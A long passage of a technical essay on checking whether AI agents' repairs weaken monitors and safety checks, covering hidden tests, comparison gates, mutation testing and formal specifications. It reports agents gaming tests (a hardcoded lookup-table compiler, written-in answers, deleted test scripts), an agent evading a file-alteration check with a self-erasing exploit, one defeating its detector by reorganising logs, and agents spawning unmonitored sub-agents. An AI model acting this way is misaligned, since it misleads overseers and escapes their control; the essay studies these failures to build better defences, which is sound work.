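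How many of AI agents' pull requests count as security changes depends on the definition. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* counted 675 among more than 33,000. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched a collection of about the same size for security-related keywords, checked the results by hand, and counted 1,293. Maintainers took longer to review these than other pull requests and merged a smaller share of them, so security changes seem to get extra attention.

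*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of 48,563 commits (saved sets of changes) by coding agents added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

| What the AI-written change affected | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Security, as counted in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | about 2% |
| Security, as counted by Siddiq and colleagues | about 4% |
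| Files that control automatic testing and release | about 7% |
| Test files, including new ones | 23% |

These categories overlap, and none matches oversight code exactly. A security change might update a password library, and the description of a change to an agent's action monitor might not mention security. The figures also come mostly from public projects, but much of the most important oversight code is probably inside AI companies.

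### What AI developers report

AI developers have the records needed for a better estimate, but so far they have published descriptions of incidents rather than rates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators, or both, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to avoid a check for altered files. We can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

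The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a lapse reported in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have shown what they missed.

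No AI repair caused this gap, so it isn't evidence of how often agents weaken checks. But it shows that an important safeguard can be missing for eleven months at a company that takes such risks seriously. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that had no innocent explanation, along with a random sample from deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. However, Anthropic also concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely to exist.

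Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, quotes two more examples. In the first, filters meant to keep records of certain experiments on deceptive AI out of Claude's training data had the wrong settings for several generations of models "without anyone noticing". In the second, an employee's agent started further agents that ran unmonitored on computers with access to very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because one of these agents accidentally deleted other jobs. They might have run for much longer if they had done nothing disruptive.

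Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring didn't cover all employees at that point. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. That should make a direct estimate easier, if someone searches the records for weakened checks and publishes the result.

### An estimate in four parts

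Without a direct measurement, the number of unnoticed cases can be written as a product:

*U* = *N* × *a* × *w* × *m*

Here *N* is the number of repairs, *a* is the share that change oversight code, *w* is the share of those repairs that weaken it, and *m* is the share of weakened checks that nobody catches. The table applies the formula to invented values.

| Factor | Invented value | Cases left | Available evidence |
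|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs (*N*) | 10,000 | 10,000 | Each developer can count its own |
| Change oversight code (*a*) | 2% | 200 | Rough substitutes only, from about 2% to 23% |
| Weaken it (*w*) | 5% | 10 | No field data |
| Nobody catches it (*m*) | 10% | 1 | No field data |

The estimate of one case in 10,000 repairs depends heavily on guesses. If the three shares are 1%, 1% and 5%, the formula gives one case in 200,000 repairs. If they are 7%, 15% and 50%, it gives more than 50 in 10,000. None of these values seems absurd, yet the highest result is about a thousand times the lowest.

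The share of cases that nobody catches is the hardest to measure, because the known cases are the ones that somebody caught. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but that figure may not apply to weakened monitors. Those bugs had already got past the company's other checks and then caused visible trouble. A weakened monitor might be easier for a reviewer to spot, or it might cause no visible trouble for years.

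The formula also leaves out how long each weakened check stays in place. Suppose a company makes 10,000 repairs a month, and each month one of them weakens a check without anyone noticing. If each fault lasts 11 months, as Anthropic's filter gap did, the company will eventually have about 11 weakened checks at any time. Finding faults sooner would reduce that number even if agents made as many mistakes.

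### What a clean audit proves

A company could estimate the rate by having experts closely examine a random sample of repairs. Suppose they examine 300 and find no weakened checks. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the company could rule out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence. When experts find no weakened checks, dividing 3 by the number of repairs examined gives the approximate upper limit.

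A clean audit of this size is therefore compatible with up to about 100 weakened checks in 10,000 repairs. In the invented example, where one repair in 10,000 weakens a check without anyone noticing, an audit of 300 repairs would miss it 97% of the time. The experts would need to examine 9,500 repairs to have a 95% chance of including it.

The result is even weaker evidence about repairs to oversight code specifically. If 2% of repairs change such code, a random sample of 300 repairs will include about six that do. Finding no problem in those six rules out only rates above about 39%.

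Examining only the repairs that change oversight code would be much more efficient. The invented company has just 200 of these, so its experts could read them all with less work than the random audit. They would still have to recognise any weakened checks. If experts noticed only half of them, a clean audit of 300 such repairs at a larger company would rule out only rates above 2%, instead of rates above 1%.

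The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that cases occur independently. In Transluce's public sessions, more than 40% of the severe cases came from one user. If weakened checks cluster similarly, 300 repairs from three teams are weaker evidence than 300 from across the company, because they could easily leave out the one team with the problem.

The company also has to know which repairs affect oversight code. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated its detector by reorganising a log. An audit limited to files labelled as monitors or permission checks would probably have missed that edit.

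## How much do held-out tests help?

Experts can closely read only a small share of AI repairs, so most repairs will depend on an automatic acceptance gate. Held-out tests are one way to strengthen the gate. The repairing system can't see or use them while it works, and the gate runs them on the finished patch.

Hiding tests makes special-casing harder because an agent can write an exception only for an input it knows about. In the permission-check example, a patch that exempted `build/notes..old` passed both tests. That patch would have failed a hidden test that required the check to allow `build/draft..old`, while the correct repair would have passed.

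A team can create a hidden suite by splitting an existing one at random or by writing new tests from the software's requirements. Writing new tests takes longer but can cover situations that the visible tests leave out. The hidden tests shouldn't require anything the agent had no way of knowing, or they will reject correct repairs. They also have to run on software that the patch can't change. Keeping the inputs secret would not have helped with GenProg's PHP patches, because a patch that crashed the interpreter badly enough passed on any input.

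### Testing features together

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) wrote hidden tests for 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests, 59 on average, that each covered one feature. After the agent finished, the researchers ran hidden tests, 93 on average, that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query. A reference solution for each task passed both sets of tests.

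The researchers measured the gap between the share of visible tests and the share of hidden tests that a program passed. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are now several releases old. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, but the share of hidden tests they passed varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps, and even the strongest had some gap. The gap for Anthropic's Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the system searched for solutions. Gaps also grew with task size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

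One task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. It then wrote a program that looked up each test in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search ranked versions by their visible score, so it chose the lookup table.

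Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features that worked separately failed together. For example, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which seems too strong. The hidden tests were also harder, so an honest agent that couldn't make the features work together would have a gap too. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to accept the code, because the code doesn't work in either case.

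Showing agents more of the tests had mixed results. When the researchers added combined-feature tests to the visible suite, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points.

### Hidden tests compared with an AI reviewer

A random split is easier to set up, but it carries over any weakness in the original tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used one on 154 hard programming-contest problems. They held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and didn't tell the agents. The agents could edit everything in their folder, including the visible tests and the script that ran them.

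Three coding agents, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, together produced 14 submissions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

| What human reviewers found | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Cheating, such as writing in the expected answers | 7 |
| A shortcut that worked on many inputs but didn't solve the problem | 3 |
| An honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
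| An honest solution that missed a rare case | 1 |

The hidden tests therefore raised some false alarms when used to detect cheating. An acceptance gate should still reject the four honest solutions, because they didn't meet the requirements.

More worryingly, three of Claude's submissions on the 145 problems with clear right answers used shortcuts that also passed all the hidden tests. The hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones and had the same gaps. No submission with hardcoded answers passed all the hidden tests on those problems.

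Another detector flagged any change to the test files. It caught Gemini editing the test script once and deleting it five or six times (the paper gives both figures), but Gemini's solution was correct every time.

The third detector was a language model judge that read each solution. On the problems with clear answers, GPT-5 as the judge made one false alarm and had no known misses. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little to a good judge. That conclusion rests on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating or shortcuts. The reviewers also mostly read submissions that some detector had already flagged, so they could have missed a cheat that all three detectors missed. The researchers note that similar judges did worse on larger codebases.

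Hidden tests still have two advantages over an AI judge. They cost less to run, and an agent can't pass them by writing a misleading comment in the code.

### When every hidden input is harmless

Gabor and colleagues describe a shortcut that returns 0 for every large input because 0 is usually the right answer. A monitor that allows every command uses much the same shortcut, since nearly all commands are harmless.

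Hiding some of the command monitor's 20 tests would not expose a repair that deleted the monitor's only rule, because all 20 test commands are harmless.

A real compiler had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision. The main test during development was a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, and the compiler passed them all. Zhao and colleagues then ran their 299 hidden compiler tests on it, including 61 invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

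The compiler passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs, but only 83.3% of the hidden tests overall. These figures imply it wrongly accepted more than 40 of the 61 invalid programs. The development suite had tested only whether valid programs gave the right output, so Claude could pass it without building the missing checks. The hidden tests exposed the fault because they included invalid programs, and would have done so even if Claude had never seen any of the other tests.

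### How many harmful cases a monitor needs

One harmful command in the hidden suite is enough to expose a monitor that never blocks, but a patch that loses only some detections is harder to catch. Suppose it misses a share *q* of the harmful commands that the monitor should block, and the suite contains *n* harmful commands chosen independently from that group. The chance that the patch passes all of them is

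*P*(pass) = (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

If the patch loses 5% of detections and the suite has 20 harmful cases, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Detections lost | Chance of passing 20 harmful cases | Cases needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The first few harmful cases therefore give the most protection for the effort. In a study of masked deletions, So and colleagues reached a similar result for rare harms. They estimated that a gate would need about 200 pairs of runs, each comparing the old harness with the new one, to have an 80% chance of catching new harm that occurs in 0.8% of trap tasks.

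In practice, independent cases are hard to write. Fifty-nine copy commands that differ only in the name of the source file are close to one test repeated 59 times. If a patch fails only on commands with a particular option, and no test uses that option, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the failure. A team would do better to list the different ways to overwrite the database and test several examples of each. It also needs to keep the harmless cases, because a monitor that blocks everything would pass every test that uses a harmful command.

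### Comparing the new check with the old one

Few teams will write 299 varied harmful commands by hand. It takes less work to run the old and new versions of the check on the same inputs and see where they disagree. A person then has to judge only the disagreements, so nobody needs to label the inputs in advance. PatchDiff compared AI patches with human fixes in a similar way, but this method doesn't need a human fix.

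The narrow fix to the command monitor blocked a copy only if the third word of the command was `prod.db`. It looked correct on the two commands in the earlier example. A comparison on more commands shows a fault:

| Command | Harmful? | Old monitor | Narrow fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cp prod.db monday.db` | no | blocked | allowed |
| `cp empty.db prod.db` | yes | blocked | blocked |
| `cp -f empty.db prod.db` | yes | blocked | allowed |
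| `mv empty.db prod.db` | yes | allowed | allowed |

The option `-f`, which forces the copy, moves `prod.db` from third place to fourth, so the narrow fix allows a command that the old monitor blocked. A gate could require a person to approve every kind of command that the old version blocked and the new one allows. Here, the person would approve the backup and reject the forced copy.

The comparison doesn't reveal the problem in the last row, because both versions allow the `mv` command, which also replaces the database. Comparing versions can show that a repair made a check worse, but not whether the original check was good enough.

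A large company could run this comparison on many real actions. At the rate reported for Anthropic's real-time monitor, a billion agent decisions would include about 21,000 blocked actions. If the company replayed them through a repaired monitor that had lost 1% of its detections, about 200 would probably no longer be blocked. Some of those would be false alarms that the repair was meant to remove, so people would still have to read them all.

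The gate should also check individual cases instead of an average. If a repair removes ten false alarms and loses one justified block, the monitor's overall accuracy goes up. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that rewrite their own skills and keep any edit that raises an average score. It tested a stricter gate that also guards against losses on single cases, which lowered the rate of such losses in 19 of 20 settings, in one setting from 36.5% to zero. *SAGE* measured task success, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that it protects safety checks.

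In a 2026 workshop paper, Kumar, Talreja and Jha proposed "semantic floors" for safety checks. According to So and colleagues, these test whether an edited safety gate still behaves like a reference version, rather than only whether it is present. This would catch an `owns` function edited to always return `True`, but So and colleagues note that a masked deletion would still pass. In ordinary code, a team could probably avoid much of this problem by testing each permission check separately as well as the whole program.

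The version each repair is compared with also matters. If the gate compares each repair with the previous one and tolerates a 1% loss of detections, then after 50 repairs that each lose 1%, the check would detect only about 61% of what it detected at the start. Comparing every repair with one fixed, trusted version prevents this decline, but someone has to update that version when the rules change.

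### How a hidden suite leaks

Zhao et al. and Gabor et al. used their hidden tests only to measure finished work. But a repair loop may run its hidden tests after every attempt and retry if the patch fails. Each result gives the loop a little information about the tests, even if the agent never sees the tests themselves.

A patch that loses 5% of detections has a 36% chance of passing a test of 20 harmful cases. If a loop submits ten different patches that each lose a different 5%, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. The agent can get a bad patch through just by retrying, without cheating or learning anything from its failures. If the gate also reports which input failed, the agent can special-case that input, and the test is no longer hidden.

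*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang separately scored the results on 600 questions that weren't used to choose versions.

After 11 to 20 rounds, reusing the same test questions had inflated the loop's own score by an average of 13.6 percentage points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

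The "winner's curse" in the title means that the version with the best score probably also had the best luck. Suppose four versions would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. If each took a separate random test of 16 questions, the best would score about 82% on average. With 256 questions, it would score about 73%. Real versions of one instruction tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the effect within a round. But a loop repeats the choice many times.

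A larger suite therefore leaks more slowly, but it doesn't always lead to better results. In the same experiments, larger test sets led to bigger real gains on a question-sorting task but not on school mathematics.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

Statisticians have methods for checking results repeatedly without being fooled by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies one to agents that edit their own instructions. Like the paired gate, the method counts only the cases where the old and new versions get different results. It treats these cases as a series of bets on the new version.

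The method starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on each case. The total grows by half if the new version wins and shrinks by half if it loses. The gate accepts the edit once the total reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

If the new version is really no better, each bet is fair at best, so the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the total is checked, so the system can stop early when the evidence is clear.

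In one experiment with no real improvement available, a simple gate that accepted any edit with a higher score let through 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. The betting gate accepted almost none. When the researcher planted one real improvement among the proposals, the betting gate accepted it and used about 18% fewer test runs than the simple gate.

The 1-in-20 limit applies to each proposed edit separately, so the gate could still accept about five of 100 useless edits. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee assumes one fixed candidate and fresh test cases, so picking the best of several candidates or reusing the cases removes it. The acceptance rules they tested didn't beat the simple gate over whole runs. In early experiments, they saw the simple gate make agents worse, as ZayxShawn had. They didn't see this in the larger study they had planned in advance.

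Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to limit errors over a whole run. Each edit gets a shrinking share of a fixed error budget:

*δₖ* = *δ*₀ / (*Z* *k* log²(*k* + 1))

Here *δ*₀ is the total chance of error the team will accept, *k* counts the tests that have drawn on the budget, and *Z* is a constant that makes the shares add up to *δ*₀. Later edits need stronger evidence, so the gate may reject real improvements or stop accepting edits. Sengupta says nobody has proved the combined method safe when an agent generates its own edits. Sengupta also left this gate out of the live coding runs because it took too long.

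As with the paired gate, none of these methods protects a safeguard that hinders the task if they measure only task success. Tests of a repaired monitor should check whether it still catches the harmful cases.

A check written in ordinary code gives the same result for the same command each time, so a single harmful command that the old version blocked and the new version allows proves that the repair lost a detection. Statistical methods that account for repeated looks at the data are more useful when the monitor is itself a language model, because its answers can vary.

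Reuse remains a problem in both cases, since any suite covers only a sample of harmful commands. A team can reduce the problem by reporting only whether a patch passed, limiting the number of attempts, and keeping a second hidden suite for the final version. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Comparing old and new checks on recently recorded actions also helps, because each week's recordings include inputs that earlier patches could not have been fitted to. The team would still have to write its own tests for attacks that no agent has tried yet.

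## Can mutation testing show whether the tests would notice a missing check?

A test protects a safety rule only if it fails when the rule is gone, and it is hard to tell from a list of tests which rules have such a test. In mutation testing, an engineer or a tool breaks the code on purpose, for example by deleting a rule from a monitor, and then runs the tests to see whether any fail.

### Planting a fault

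Mutation testing starts with code that passes its tests. A tool makes a copy, called a mutant, with one small fault, such as a missing statement or a condition that is always true. The tool then runs the tests on the mutant and counts it as killed if any test fails. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the tests have a gap at that point.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If `x` is always a whole number, for example, changing `x > 0` to `x >= 1` makes no difference. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, so the mutation score leaves them out:

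mutation score = *K* / (*M* − *E*)

Here *M* is the number of mutants, *E* the number that are equivalent, and *K* the number killed. If a tool creates 20 mutants, 2 of them are equivalent and the tests kill 9, the score is 50%. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people have to judge some by hand, and many published scores include equivalent mutants as survivors.

The idea behind mutation testing comes from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). They observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, and called this the coupling effect. The method also assumes that a competent programmer's code is either right or close to right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues examined both assumptions in theory and by experiment in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). If both hold, tests that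 reject all the slightly wrong versions of a program will also reject most of the badly wrong ones.

Neither assumption is safe for an AI agent that rewrites a whole monitor, but deleting a check is a simpler case. Mutation tools make much the same edits as Kali, the repair tool that could only remove functionality. They delete statements and force conditions to go one way. If a test that passes on the current code fails on a mutant with one rule deleted, it will also fail on a repair that makes only that deletion. If the developers of libtiff had run mutation testing before GenProg was used on it, a mutant without the overflow check would have survived, showing them that no test protected the check.

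### Three rules and 20 harmless tests

Suppose the team rewrites its command monitor to cover more ways of overwriting `prod.db`. The new version is a single expression with three rules, where `w[-1]` is the last word of the command.

```
def allowed(command):
    w = command.split()
    return not ((w[0] == "cp" and w[-1] == "prod.db")
             or (w[0] == "mv" and w[-1] == "prod.db")
             or ("-f" in w and w[-1] == "prod.db"))
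```

The copy rule and the move rule each block one command. The force rule blocks any command that includes the option `-f` and ends in `prod.db`, such as `ln -f empty.db prod.db`, which replaces the database with a link to an empty file.

The team's 20 tests all use harmless commands. Python has to evaluate all three rules before it can allow a command, so these tests reach 100% line coverage of this function. Unlike the older monitor's `return False`, the blocking code here isn't on a separate line, so line coverage can't show that it is untested.

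The table shows what happens when a tool deletes each rule in turn, first with the 20 harmless tests and then with three harmful ones.

| Version | 20 harmless tests | `cp empty.db prod.db` | `mv empty.db prod.db` | `ln -f empty.db prod.db` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | all pass | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Copy rule deleted | all pass | **allowed** | blocked | blocked |
| Move rule deleted | all pass | blocked | **allowed** | blocked |
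| Force rule deleted | all pass | blocked | blocked | **allowed** |

The harmless tests kill none of the three mutants. Each harmful test kills one, so adding all three raises the mutation score from 0% to 100% while line coverage stays the same.

A real tool would also plant other faults, which can make a weak suite look better than it is. One mutant might block every command, which would make all 20 harmless tests fail. Another might change the second `==` in the copy rule to `!=`, which would block Monday's backup. With these two and the three deletions, the harmless tests kill 2 mutants out of 5 and score 40%, but they miss every mutant that only lets more commands through. A team testing a monitor should count the mutants that only let more through separately.

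### When two rules block the same command

The copy rule and the force rule both block `cp -f empty.db prod.db`. A team might well choose that command as its test because it seems to cover both rules.

| Harmful test | Copy rule deleted | Force rule deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cp -f empty.db prod.db` | survives | survives | killed |
| `cp empty.db prod.db` | killed | survives | killed |
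| `ln -f empty.db prod.db` | survives | killed | killed |

If the team had only the first test, a repair could delete either rule and the test would still pass, because the other rule would block the command. To protect both rules, the team needs one test input that only the copy rule blocks and another that only the force rule blocks.

Sometimes no input can distinguish a mutant from the original program. Suppose someone widens the move rule to cover `cp` as well as `mv`. The wider rule now blocks everything the copy rule blocks, so deleting the copy rule produces an equivalent mutant. Budd and colleagues found the same problem in decision tables, which list the conditions for each action. If one condition always implies another, removing the second changes nothing. No general procedure can determine whether one condition implies another.

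The team can still check that its tests cover copying by planting a fault that takes `cp` out of both rules at once. The test `cp empty.db prod.db` kills this mutant. (Gates that remove one safeguard at a time use the same idea, but measure harm in trial runs.)

Equivalent mutants, which engineers normally discard as a nuisance, deserve a closer look in oversight code. A rule whose deletion changes nothing may be a spare safeguard, and losing it would be a masked deletion. Planting faults in pairs becomes harder as rules are added, however, because the number of pairs grows from 3 for three rules to 1,225 for 50.

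### Do tests that kill mutants also catch real bugs?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. The researchers compared each program's tests with and without a test that exposed the bug. If mutants resemble real bugs, the extra test should also kill mutants that the other tests missed. It did so for 73% of the bugs.

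Part of that success came from extra tests that ran more of the program. When the extra test ran no new lines, it killed more mutants in 59% of comparisons. About 17% of the bugs matched no mutant, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports similar evidence from 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed at Google. For 1,043 of them (about 70%), mutation testing of the faulty code would have produced a mutant that the existing tests missed but the test added with the fix killed. The existing tests already ran that code, so line coverage would not have revealed the gap. Most of these mutants came from removing a block of statements, which is encouraging for detecting missing checks.

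The mutation score itself is a weaker guide. A large test suite tends to kill more mutants and find more bugs just because it has more tests. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reports that, after controlling for suite size, the score correlated only weakly with the detection of real bugs in both C and Java programs. It also reports that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real bug, so the rest mostly added noise. However, the suites with the highest scores found significantly more bugs than random suites of the same size.

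A team therefore learns little about a monitor's tests from a rise in the score from 60% to 65%. Looking at which mutants survived is more useful. If a surviving mutant is missing a safety rule, the team knows exactly which test to write, whatever the overall score.

### How well do open-source agents test this code?

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) audited the tests of ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw, OpenHands and Aider. It focused on the parts of each harness that depend on a model's output, such as the code that reads a proposed command and decides whether to run it. The tests ran an average of 44% of the lines in this code and killed 34% of the mutants planted in it.

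About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but no test detected the fault. Line coverage would have revealed only the first group.

Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of these lines and killed 71% of the mutants, while RD-Agent's ran 5% and killed 4%. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools for faking realistic model replies and whole sequences of actions, which made it much easier to test code deep inside the harness.

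The audit also sampled 700 decision points, 30 of which enforced a policy on what the agent may do. These policy guards had the best coverage of any type of decision. The tests exercised every outcome for half of them, compared with about a quarter of the whole sample.

The researchers suggest that policy guards are easy to cover because a test can replace the policy function with a stand-in that always returns "allow" or "block". Such a test checks that the agent stops when it receives a "block", but it never runs the rules that produce the result, so it would still pass if a repair deleted them.

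### Tests written by language models

Language models can write the missing tests and easily reach high line coverage. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, like other work, treats coverage as a weak measure of whether tests find faults, and it barely distinguishes one AI-written suite from another. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) tried 40 combinations of model and prompt, and median line coverage was 100% in every one.

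Mutation scores vary more. In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), a system running GPT-4o, now an old model, reached 92% line coverage and killed 84% of mutants. The system in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gave the model feedback on the mutants its tests had missed, and killed about 89% of mutants in two sets of small Java programs. Code that handles a model's output is harder to test. A test generator that Xiong and Ge's team built for agent harnesses caught 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best general-purpose generator caught 2.

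Meta uses language models both to plant faults and to write tests. Its system, ACH, starts with a description of a worrying kind of bug. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on privacy bugs, in which the model read a past bug and planted similar ones across 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's apps. ACH kept the faulty versions that passed all the existing tests and tried to write a new test to catch each one.

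ACH produced 571 new tests, 277 of which added no line coverage. A team that judged tests by coverage would have thrown those away. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, though they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

Many of the planted faults did not change how the code behaved. In about a quarter of the mutants that the researchers checked by hand, the model had only added a comment, sometimes one describing a bug that wasn't there. A second AI agent, meant to spot these equivalent mutants, found only 47% of them. After the team stripped out the added comments and automatically discarded identical copies, the combined system found 96%.

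ACH's approach would suit oversight code well. A team could describe past incidents in which a monitor let something through, and ask a model to plant similar faults in the current monitor. But ACH produced only 571 tests from the 4,660 mutants it classified as real faults, so people would still have to deal with many mutants that the tests don't catch.

### What it costs

Each mutant needs its own test run. Google's study of 1,502 bugs used almost 400,000 mutants and over 33 million runs of groups of tests. For everyday use, Google creates mutants only for lines that a developer has just changed and that some test already runs, with at most one per line.

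Reading the results also takes time. In *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), the same Google researchers report that developers at first considered only 15% of the reported mutants useful. The team used developers' complaints to filter out unhelpful ones, and the useful share rose to 89% over six years.

One of those filters skips log statements, because developers rarely want to test them. That makes sense for most programs, but not for code that logs an agent's actions. A tool with this filter might never plant a fault like agent 114's, which removed the markers from the log. A team would have to turn the filter off for files that contain such code.

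A permission check is usually small enough for a team to try every fault the tool can introduce. If the tool generates 200 mutants and the tests take one second to run on each, the full run takes under four minutes.

### Faults that nobody plants

A mutation tool changes existing code, so it can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote. The three-rule monitor has two faults even though its tests kill every mutant with a rule deleted. It allows `cp empty.db prod.db > log.txt`, which overwrites the database and saves any messages in a file, because the last word is `log.txt` rather than `prod.db`. It also blocks `tail -f prod.db`, which only displays the file, because `-f` means something different in `tail`.

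The Google researchers found the same limit. They examined 50 of the bugs that no mutant had matched, and for 23 they could not think of a sensible kind of mutation that would have helped. They believe mutation testing helps show whether a program carries out its algorithm correctly, but not whether it uses the right algorithm.

### When the monitor is a model

If the monitor is a language model, a team can delete a sentence from the model's instructions, since there is no line of code for each rule to delete. A single test run then proves little, because the model's answers vary.

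Suppose a monitor blocks a certain harmful command in 95% of runs, but in only 60% after someone deletes one sentence from its instructions. A test that runs the monitor once would miss the deletion 60% of the time. A test that runs it ten times and requires at least nine blocks would miss the deletion only about 5% of the time, but it would also fail the intact monitor about 9% of the time and use ten times as much compute.

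A strong model may also block the command even without the sentence, and then the mutant survives although the test is good.

### Why the tests have to come before the repair

If an agent repairs a monitor by deleting a rule, mutation testing can no longer plant faults in that rule. A tool like Google's, which mutates only added or modified lines, would have nothing to mutate in a patch that only deletes lines. Tests that the agent writes afterwards may not help either, because they are likely to treat the repaired monitor's behavior as correct, including anything it now wrongly allows.

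The team should therefore run mutation testing on the old monitor before the agent starts work. It would set aside the failing test from the complaint, delete each rule in turn, and write a test with a harmful case for every deletion that the remaining tests miss. The agent would not have permission to change those tests.

Meta does something similar for ordinary code changes. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a proposed change, infers its purpose and lists ways it could go wrong. It plants those faults in the old version and writes tests that catch them. If one of these tests passes on the old version but fails on the new one, the change may have introduced a bug. The team contacted engineers about 41 such test failures, and the engineers confirmed 8 as real bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. Checking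 a false alarm took an engineer only a few minutes.

Tests based on the old version can preserve the very bug that a repair is meant to fix. The original command monitor wrongly blocked any copy that mentioned `prod.db`. A tool asked to kill the mutant without that rule could write a test requiring the monitor to block `cp prod.db tuesday.db`. The test would pass on the old monitor and fail on the mutant, as intended, but it would also fail on every correct repair, because that command only makes Tuesday's backup. Someone who knows what the monitor is for has to confirm that each command the new tests require it to block is harmful.

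## What can a formal specification guarantee about a repaired check?

A test runs a safety check on one command and compares the result with the correct answer. A formal proof shows by logical steps that the code always meets a formal specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the code must do. The proof can cover every possible command, including ones nobody has thought of.

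A program called a proof checker goes through the steps of a proof, so a team doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. That makes proofs a good match for AI agents. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again. The checker is a small program, and getting an invalid proof past it is close to impossible.

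However, the proof guarantees only what the specification states, and someone has to decide what that should be.

### No bypass and no loss

The command monitor is supposed to stop an AI agent from overwriting `prod.db`. Its team might want a no-bypass specification, under which no command runs unless the monitor has allowed it:

*Ran* ⊆ *Allowed*

Here *Ran* is the set of commands that run, *Allowed* is the set that the monitor had allowed beforehand, and ⊆ means that every command in *Ran* is also in *Allowed*. This specification is about the program around the monitor. An edit would violate it by adding an administrator shortcut past the monitor, or by making the program add an option to a command after the monitor had allowed it.

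The patch that deletes the monitor's only rule still meets the no-bypass specification. The monitor then allows every command, so every command that runs has been allowed.

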